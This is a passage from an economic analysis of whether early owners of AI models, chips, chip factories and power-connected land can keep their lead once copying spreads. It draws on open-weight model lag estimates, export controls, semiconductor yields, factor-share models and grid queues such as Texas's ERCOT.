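Under a stricter test, where the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at about 153. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

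The lag between open-weight and frontier models has not changed much. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Raschka counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models.

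All these figures depend on the choice of tests. In October 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. Claude still scored 58, but Kimi now scored 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed.

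The new index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of it, so developers have less opportunity to train for it. This is probably part of the reason open-weight models lag on it. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. But Artificial Analysis also added new kinds of coding and science tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those.

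The lag is probably between three and ten months, with the longer estimates being better guides to unfamiliar work. This is at least as fast as Mansfield found for ordinary new products, whose details leaked in about a year. In the example of the 1,000 sites, the early owner had one good method and lost its advantage when the others copied it. A leading AI laboratory, however, usually has a better model by the time competitors match the old one. Although each method leaks, the laboratory keeps its lead of a few months and can use the better model in that time to claim things that can't be copied.

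### How owners keep models exclusive

Secrecy is the easiest way to delay copying, but it conflicts with selling the product, because every customer who can use a model can also collect its answers. If a company withholds the model or offers it only to chosen customers, competitors have nothing to distil. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its index covers only models with enough public test results, so its estimate of the gap may be too small.

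A company that sells access can set conditions. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it says the three laboratories broke its terms of service. The laboratories gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic now looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks certain kinds of account more carefully and shares information with other laboratories. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Terms of service alone are weak protection, partly because, as Fortune (2026) observed, it is unclear where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins.

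Governments can exclude people from AI models more forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access to Fable over security fears.

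Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said such vetting should not become the long-term norm. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

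The 19-day withdrawal was short compared with a lag of several months, and it probably did little to change the balance between competitors. A permanent system of permissions could change it more. If a vetted company receives each new model two months before an equally rich company outside the group, the two no longer have the same options, even if the outsider is able to use the model and willing to pay for it.

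These controls work only while the weights are private. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Deleting the page would not remove the copies others have already made.

### What it takes to run a copy

If two firms download Kimi K3.1 Pro, they have identical software, but the one with 10,000 chips can run about ten times as many copies as the one with 1,000 comparable chips.

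The model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives 104 billion of these active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter. If a firm has $C$ useful operations per second, the model has $P$ active parameters and each copy writes $v$ tokens per second, the number of copies is

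$$N = \frac{C}{2Pv}.$$

Take an illustrative chip that performs 200 trillion useful operations per second and has 200 gigabytes of memory, and let each copy write 50 tokens per second. One chip's worth of computing then supports about 19 copies of Kimi:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{14}}{2 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times 50} \approx 19.$$

The smaller firm can run about 19,000 copies and the larger one about 192,000. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the firms need 1.5 and 15 megawatts, respectively. Real systems lose some capacity to reading long documents and moving data between chips, but this affects both firms.

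A firm that is short of chips can choose a smaller model. The table applies the same assumptions to three open-weight models, with sizes and scores from Artificial Analysis and one byte of memory per parameter.

| Model | Index score | Active parameters | Chips needed to hold one set of weights | Copies on 1,000 chips | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 104 billion | 14 | 19,000 | 192,000 |
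| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 16 billion | 3 | 125,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 billion | 1 | 74,000 | 741,000 |

With DeepSeek's model, the smaller firm could run 125,000 copies, about two-thirds the number of Kimi copies the larger firm could run. But these would be less capable, and the larger firm could also switch to DeepSeek's model and regain its tenfold lead in copies.

The fourth column shows a threshold. An owner with five chips can't run Kimi at a useful speed, even though Moonshot shares the weights. Renting avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis lists 19 companies that offer the model. Moonshot itself charged $10 per million output tokens when Willison tried it. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second all day produces 4.3 million tokens, which costs about $43 plus the charge for input such as instructions and documents. Somebody with a modest budget can therefore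 use the same model as somebody with a huge one, but can run only a few copies at a time.

Cheaper computing may not remove this limit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices and estimated that the price of AI of a given quality was falling by about half each year. But the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

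Romer's equation implies that, for any given model, the firm with a tenth of the chips runs a tenth of the copies, so copying doesn't change the ratio of copies between the two firms.

The ratio might not stay constant if the copies do AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought laboratories' own models gave them perhaps noticeable but not decisive help, and expected that to change within a few years. A laboratory that can run ten times as many copies of the best models could then improve its methods faster, and its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in chips did not. This depends on how quickly the larger laboratory finds improvements compared with how quickly they leak.

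## Chip factories and the machines inside them

Only a few factories in the world can make the chips that run the best AI models. A chip factory is rival, because a production line that is busy with one customer's chips cannot make another's. But anyone with enough money, machines and trained staff can build another factory, which is not true of the plot of land beside the power station. How much this helps the strategy-stealing argument depends on how much a new factory costs, how long it takes to build, and whether somebody can stop a competitor from building one.

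### From a design to a working chip

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips and usually pay others to make them. A design is a set of computer files that specify where billions of transistors go, so it is non-rival, like the disk-drive design in Romer's example.

A factory prints the design onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, then other machines etch the pattern into the material or deposit a new layer. The factory repeats this dozens of times. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nanometres, and the best of these, called immersion machines, shine the light through a film of water to sharpen the image.

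The factory then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Without fast memory, the logic dies would sit idle waiting for data. In the last step, packaging, a company mounts the logic and memory side by side on a piece of silicon full of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip contains two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, according to Epoch AI.

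| Step | Main holders | What a competitor could copy | What it would have to buy, build or learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Huawei | Design files | Mature software and experienced designers |
| EUV machines | ASML | Drawings | Precision parts and the skill to assemble them |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan; SMIC in China | Process recipes | Lithography machines and trained staff |
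| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the US; CXMT in China | Stack designs | Memory factories with few defects |
| Packaging | TSMC | Layouts | Packaging lines that nobody has reserved |

TSMC recently copied its own factories in another country, and its spending there gives a good idea of what a leading factory costs. In 2024 it put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. In March 2025 it raised its planned spending on the site to $165 billion, which would pay for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

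TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production at the end of 2024, about four and a half years later. In 2023 it postponed the start because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. TSMC already knew the recipes and was one of ASML's biggest customers. A competitor that stole the recipes would still lack the technicians and the machines, so it would probably take longer.

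### Why drawings are not enough

Suppose a competitor obtained a complete set of drawings for an EUV machine. To make the light, the machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, and even a very good mirror absorbs about 30% of it. After ten mirrors, the share of the light that remains is

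$$0.7^{10} \approx 2.8\%.$$

If the competitor's mirrors reflect 60% of the light instead of 70%, only 0.6% of the light remains. Each mirror is only slightly worse, but the machine has just over a fifth as much light to print with and works correspondingly slowly. The drawings may specify the right shape and coating, but the competitor still has to learn how to polish a mirror that well. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so even ASML's engineers could not explain every step of making them.

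Knowledge of this kind is called tacit because people hold it in their skills and habits and have never fully written it down. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give stealth fighters as an example. The knowledge needed to make them has built up across whole organisations, so a rival country cannot get it from a licence or stolen blueprints, or even by kidnapping engineers. General Electric's turbine blades were easier to copy, because a firm that already knew how to work metal could use the stolen drawings and metal formulas to make a single part.

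Tacit knowledge also affects how many working chips a factory gets from each wafer. If defects fall at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, the fraction of dies of area $A$ that have no defect is

$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

With a die of 4 square centimetres, about the size of each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 950 chip, a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre gets 67% good dies, while a factory with 0.4 gets 20%. These defect rates are illustrative, but they show that two factories with the same design and machines can differ more than threefold in their output of good dies. Engineers reduce the defect density $D$ by tracking down one cause after another over many thousands of wafers.

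Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave its Ascend 950 smaller logic dies so that more of them would work. The chip relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature, than the previous Ascend 910C did. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. They were about 6.65 square centimetres, and at 0.4 defects per square centimetre, only 7% of dies that size would work.

Capable AI might shorten this learning by suggesting better experiments. But each experiment still takes time on a physical machine, so an owner with more machines can learn faster.

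A chipmaker still depends on ASML after receiving a machine. In the second quarter of 2026, €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold (ASML, 2026). A thief who managed to build a working copy would also have to build an organisation to keep it running.

### How far China has got without the best machines

Export controls have made China a fairly good test of what copying can achieve when the original can't be bought. China has money, engineers and plenty of electricity, but ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there because the Dutch government would not allow it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to HBM.

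The chip controls had gaps from the beginning. Nvidia could never legally sell its H100 in China, but Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that it could legally sell two modified chips, the A800 and H800, for about a year. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms also stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the memory controls took effect.

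More recently, both governments have set rules that together leave Chinese technology companies almost nowhere to use Nvidia's H200 without breaking one of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the conditions of sale allow Chinese customers to use the chip only inside China, while Beijing has told domestic technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

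Chinese companies therefore depend increasingly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even this overstates what China can do alone, because about a third of Huawei's chips contain foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Half of the chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity.

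If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in computing power would be the product of two gaps: how much more usable memory Nvidia has, and how much more computing it gets from each gigabyte. Epoch AI's estimates for these are:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | about 200 times | about 100 times |

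The first row supports the strategy-stealing argument, because it shows CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, quickly learning to make HBM. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's over the same two years, so a nearly sevenfold gain in memory only halves the total gap. Leading AI laboratories also stay ahead by continuing to improve, but the best open-weight models are only months behind theirs, while Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

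Some people think the gap is much smaller. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind", which Chris McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Neither is neutral. Huang wants permission to sell chips to China, and McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, which tightened the export controls. Huawei competes better on whole systems than on individual chips. It plans to join up to 8,192 chips in a single fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but it has not published figures showing how well such a large network performs.

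A Chinese lithography industry would weaken the controls most, but it is still small. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China started producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. The target is five machines a year, against ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A Chinese EUV prototype had made no chips by August. SMIC can make finer features with DUV machines by printing one layer in several exposures, but this is slow and expensive. Epoch AI expects this method to keep SMIC at about the 5-nanometre level, with about half TSMC's transistor density, until at least the end of the decade.

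In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, as Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. The light sources in commercial machines produce several hundred watts. All else equal, a 15-watt source would need 20 times as long for each exposure as a 300-watt source. The company says 90% of the parts are Chinese and promises a commercial version within three to five years.

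Experts who spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China announced a less advanced lithography machine years ago, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it for mass production. Even with a light source, China would also need the machine's mirrors.

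The result is visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the data centre's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

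The estimate's 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Comparing the biggest sites is also a poor guide to national totals, and it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres just outside China. These rentals may shrink. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that in November the US government and American AI laboratories acted simultaneously against foreign rentals, smuggled chips and distillation.

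The main constraint on Chinese companies is that too few chips are available to buy at any price. Buildings and the price of Huawei's chips are lesser constraints. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, and the project has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

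Purchases would close the gap much faster than copying. Exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Export controls break the symmetry that Taylor's proof needs, because a Chinese company with the same money and plan as an American one can't make the same purchases. Scarcity alone would not have broken it, since in an open market a company with 1% of the money could still have bought about 1% of the chips.

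### Growing supply and full order books

The 1,000-site example assumed a fixed number of sites, but the supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time, the total stock grows at the same rate, and a head start soon becomes small. An owner who holds half of all AI chips today and buys no more would have 20% of the world's computing power after one year and 8% after two, even if none of the old chips wore out. By contrast, the early owner in the example kept 31 of the 1,000 sites permanently.

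Early buyers can do better by buying future production. Suppose they own the whole existing stock and have reserved 80% of the next two years' output. A latecomer has half the industry's money but can buy only the remaining 20%. From the third year nobody has reservations, so the latecomer gets half of the output. The table starts with output of 100 units in the first year and an existing stock of 67 units, which is the total earlier output if production had been growing 2.5-fold a year.

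| End of year | Latecomer's share if output grows 2.5-fold a year | Latecomer's share if output stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 17% | 15% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 30% |

With fast growth, the latecomer recovers most of its share two years after the reservations end, assuming it still has half the money by then. If the early buyers earned a lot from their chips in the first two years, they could reserve the third year as well, and the latecomer would have to wait longer with less money. Sytsma uses a model to warn about this kind of feedback.

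Chipmakers are ordering well ahead. In July, ASML expected to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and was considering a similar increase for 2028, to about 110. Its managers said these increases would fit into existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of a call with investors. But by October, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and it was looking into a further expansion, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. A new chipmaker that ordered today would probably have to wait behind customers who committed earlier, even if it could pay the full price.

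Memory is also in short supply. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. Even so, Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because supplies are limited and prices have risen.

ASML's annual output of EUV machines is growing by about 30%, far more slowly than the computing power of the chips. Better chip designs, upgrades to existing machines and a larger share of factory capacity for AI can make up the difference for a while. If these gains ran out, the supply of chips would grow at a rate closer to that of the machines, and reserved capacity would protect early buyers for longer.

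### When a supply chain gives lasting leverage

Ding and Dafoe offer a way to judge which assets deserve a government's attention. They call it a rough formula:

$$\text{strategic level} = \text{importance} \times \text{externality} \times \text{nationalization}.$$

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect that individual firms or armed services ignore because it falls on others. For example, a firm that buys all its chips from one foreign supplier may not consider how a cutoff would affect its country. Nationalization, in this formula, is the degree to which the effect benefits or harms one country more than its rivals. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are important, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so controlling them gives little leverage.

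A supplier can threaten to cut a country off from a good that is essential, has few substitutes and comes from only a few places, but the threat may not last. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade stopped the shipments, but Germany learned to make synthetic nitrogen and kept fighting.

Leverage lasts longer when making a substitute takes experience that the target can gain only by producing. Ding and Dafoe call this a cumulative advantage and note that such advantages usually fade as a technology matures. Steelmaking, for example, became standardised and spread to many countries. Chips have been an exception because they keep improving, so by the time a newcomer masters one generation, the leaders are working on the next. If progress in chips slowed, China's chances of catching up would be much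 better.

An embargo on chips or machines also works more slowly than one on oil. An army burns its oil and soon needs more, but a chip keeps working for years after the supplier stops selling, as does a lithography machine if its owner can maintain it. SMIC still makes Huawei's chips with DUV machines from abroad. The controls mainly deny China improvements and growth, which matters a great deal while computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year and would matter less if that growth stopped.

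No country owns the whole supply chain. The United States designs most of the best chips, but it relies on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, so its leverage depends on its allies' cooperation. Ding and Dafoe pointed out in 2021 that American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. If the United States alone stopped selling this equipment to China, companies in Europe and Japan could take over the business and gain the revenue and experience.

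The same may now be happening inside China. Every customer who cannot buy from Nvidia is a potential customer for Huawei, whose software is years less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. If Chinese laboratories have to keep using Huawei's chips, they will find more faults, and Huawei will get the practice it needs to fix them.

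## Land, power plants and grid connections

If every firm can run the same models on similar chips, they will all get much the same advice about where to build a data centre. The advice costs almost nothing, so the firms will spend their money outbidding one another for the best site.

Suppose a data centre on that site would earn $30 million a year after every cost except land, while the same data centre on the best site still vacant would earn $20 million. Each firm would pay up to $10 million a year extra for the better site, and if several of them compete, the landowner gets roughly that. Then somebody invents a cooling method that doubles earnings on both sites, and the method leaks to the other firms. The sites now earn $60 million and $40 million, so the premium the landowner can charge rises to roughly $20 million a year, though the landowner contributed nothing to the increase.

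Economists call this kind of income rent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define rent as a return above what is necessary to induce an activity. They contrast it with the normal return, which investors require to make a particular investment. Nobody would build a chip factory they expected to earn nothing, but a plot of land exists whether or not it earns anything.

### How land's share of income changes

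Whether landowners get a larger part of the whole economy's income depends on how easily producers can use machines in place of land. Let $L$ be the amount of land, $K$ the amount of machines, including AI, and $Y$ total output. A common way to relate them is the constant-elasticity production function,

$$Y = \left(aL^r + bK^r\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{s-1}{s},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The number $s$ is the elasticity of substitution. If land becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, producers use about $s$% less land per machine.

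Suppose each input earns what an extra unit of it would add to output. Land then earns $aL^rY^{1-r}$ in total and machines earn $bK^rY^{1-r}$, so

$$\frac{\text{land's share}}{\text{machines' share}} = \frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^r.$$

If land starts with 10% of income and machines with 90%, the ratio of land's income to machines' income is 1/9. Suppose machines then grow tenfold while the amount of land stays the same. With $s = 0.5$, $r$ is −1, so the ratio rises tenfold to 10/9 and land's share rises to 10/19, or about 53%. With $s = 2$, $r$ is 0.5, so the ratio falls by a factor of about 3.2 and land's share drops to about 3%.

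| Elasticity $s$ | Land's share after machines grow tenfold | Land's share after machines grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 26% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3% | 1% |

Landowners get richer in absolute terms in both cases. After tenfold growth in machines, their income is about 28 times as high with $s = 0.5$ and nearly three times as high with $s = 2$. Total output grows more when land is easy to replace, increasing 8.7-fold with $s = 2$ but only 5.3-fold with $s = 0.5$. With $s = 0.5$, even an unlimited number of machines could raise output no more than tenfold, because land would limit production.

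An owner with 1% of both the land and the machines gets 1% of the income whatever $s$ is, so none of this undermines the strategy-stealing argument by itself. Shares change only between owners who hold land and machines in different proportions, as many ordinary savers do.

### Which elasticity fits

Economists have written more about how AI will divide income between machines and workers than about land's share. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) observes that in every canonical model of automation and growth, sufficiently advanced automation pushes labour's share of income towards zero. This result doesn't determine how the owners of machines and land would divide the rest.

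Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz expect that growth will eventually be limited by a factor that nobody can reproduce. They write that "all the benefits of technological progress will accrue to that factor", a passage quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz*, a commentary by land-tax campaigners. If that factor is land, real wages fall and landowners receive the gains. This resembles the low-elasticity case, where extra machines eventually add almost nothing.

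According to the economist Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below one. These estimates are of limited help here because land is a different input and AI is an unusual kind of capital. Recent models of AI make opposite assumptions. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) assumes an elasticity below one between tasks, so whatever AI can't do remains a bottleneck, while *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses an elasticity of 2 between AI and labour as its main value.

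*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls the question empirically contested and warns that the elasticity may not be stable. It also takes seriously an objection by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who thinks much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and firms' pricing power, not productive machines. If housing accounts for much of the rise, the share of income going to scarce building land has probably been growing already, at least in expensive cities.

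These sources don't estimate the elasticity between land and AI-run machines, so 53% and 3% are both possible. The elasticity probably depends on how long producers have to adjust. A firm whose chips arrive next month can't do much about a missing power line. Over ten years, it can build in another state, generate its own electricity or perhaps put its data centres in orbit. Land's share could therefore rise at first and fall later.

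### How a data centre gets its electricity

Bare land is rarely a large part of the cost of a data centre. At $100,000 an acre, a generous 1,000-acre campus would cost $100 million, less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's $35.8 billion cost estimate for Colossus 2. Developers compete for land with a large supply of electricity.

A developer usually gets a grid connection by securing a site and applying to the local grid operator. The operator studies whether its lines, transformers and power stations can serve the new load without causing failures elsewhere. If they can't, the developer has to wait for upgrades and may have to pay for some of them. Many other projects are waiting for the same studies and upgrades, so the operator keeps a queue. A developer who doesn't want to wait can install generators, but then needs turbines, a gas supply and a pollution permit.

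The International Energy Agency thinks the basic difficulty is that data centres can be built faster than the grid can expand. According to its *Electricity 2026* (2026), a data centre takes one to three years to build, while new grid infrastructure takes five to fifteen years to plan, permit and complete. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, including renewable power, storage and large consumers such as data centres. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average.

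Gas turbines are also slow to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that they took almost five years on average from order to delivery, compared with about two years in 2021. Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) that the American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for 2031. By November the company's orders for all products were worth $197 billion, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

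| What a developer may have to wait for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1–3 years |
| Sensors and software that let an existing line carry more in good weather | 1–2 years |
| Better wires on an existing line | 3–4 years |
| A gas turbine | almost 5 years |
| A new high-voltage line | 7 years or more |

Texas has one of the longest queues. In June the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had 438 gigawatts of requests from large consumers, almost 90% of them data centres. The state has approved a new review process, whose first group of projects is called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August the total was an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

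The record for peak electricity demand in Texas is about 85 gigawatts, and the queue is more than five times that. Developers will surely not build all of it, because a developer who wants one data centre has good reason to apply in several places and see which connection comes first. The queue is therefore a poor forecast of demand, but it still delays the serious projects in it.

### How Colossus 2 got power quickly

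Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, avoided most of this waiting at its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the electrical capacity for the site's computing hardware at 946 megawatts. Epoch's default allowance for a site like this adds 40% for cooling and other losses, so the data centre would need about 1,320 megawatts at its peak.

Workers began clearing land for xAI's data center, beside an existing building, in February 2025. By October, about 110,000 processors were running, with an estimated 239 megawatts of IT power. The site reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June, less than sixteen months after the clearing began. The research firm SemiAnalysis says xAI built in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen.

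Residents and officials in Memphis objected to more gas generation there, so in July 2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from the data centre. Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The 114-acre site soon had seven turbines with a combined capacity of about 245 megawatts. Global Energy Monitor's *Colossus 2 power station 1.0*, an entry in a database of power plants, lists 266 megawatts. xAI also installed a large bank of batteries at the data centre.

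xAI kept adding turbines, and in April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running them without permits. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, but the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked a court for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 as operational in August, but a power supply that depends on a regulator continuing to tolerate it is less secure than an ordinary grid connection.

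Other firms could copy much of this by looking for a disused power plant across a state line and parking mobile turbines on it. But the Southaven plant is taken, and the next regulator may be stricter after seeing the lawsuit. Taylor distinguishes between an action and the rule behind it. The rule here, "get power wherever approval is fastest", is easy to copy, but what a firm gains by following it depends on which places are left.

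### Scarcity from physics and scarcity from rules

Moving the turbines six miles from Tennessee to Mississippi changed which regulator had to approve them, but did not make them any easier to build. Rules were therefore part of the reason power was scarce in Memphis.

Grids have to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids could connect 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of the advanced projects now waiting worldwide. Most of this, 750 to 900 gigawatts, would come from non-firm connections, which let customers connect sooner if they accept that the operator can limit their supply at certain times.

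Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts, and its existing customers use up to 900 megawatts during 200 hours of the year and never more than 700 in the other 8,560. A data centre that needs full power at all times can have only 100 megawatts. One that accepts a non-firm connection can have 300 if it cuts its use by up to 200 megawatts during those 200 hours, which means losing at most about 1.5% of its electricity over the year. The line can then serve a data centre three times as large without any new construction. The IEA's global figure includes many solar and wind farms, so it doesn't translate directly into room for data centres, but the principle is the same.

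There are also physical limits. A wire that carries too much current overheats, and new lines take steel, copper and years of work. Equipment shortages are partly physical and partly a result of manufacturers' earlier decisions about capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine waiting times to start falling by 2027 as manufacturers expand, but it doesn't expect much effect on new power stations until 2030 or later.

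Land and energy set the ultimate limit, which is much further away. Suppose solar panels need 7 acres per megawatt and produce a quarter of their maximum output on average. One gigawatt of continuous supply then needs 28,000 acres of panels, plus batteries for the night. Meeting all 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas this way would take about 13 million acres, or 8% of the state. People could find that much land, but ten times as much demand would need more than three-quarters of Texas, and land would then be physically scarce.

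For the next decade or so, early owners' lead is mainly in securing approvals, grid upgrades and equipment. That lead is less permanent than owning the last available land would be, because governments can change rules and factories can expand. But rules can also favour early owners. In August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, halted new data centre connections to the ERCOT grid until an audit of the queue was complete, which did not delay data centres that were already running. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (reported in Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

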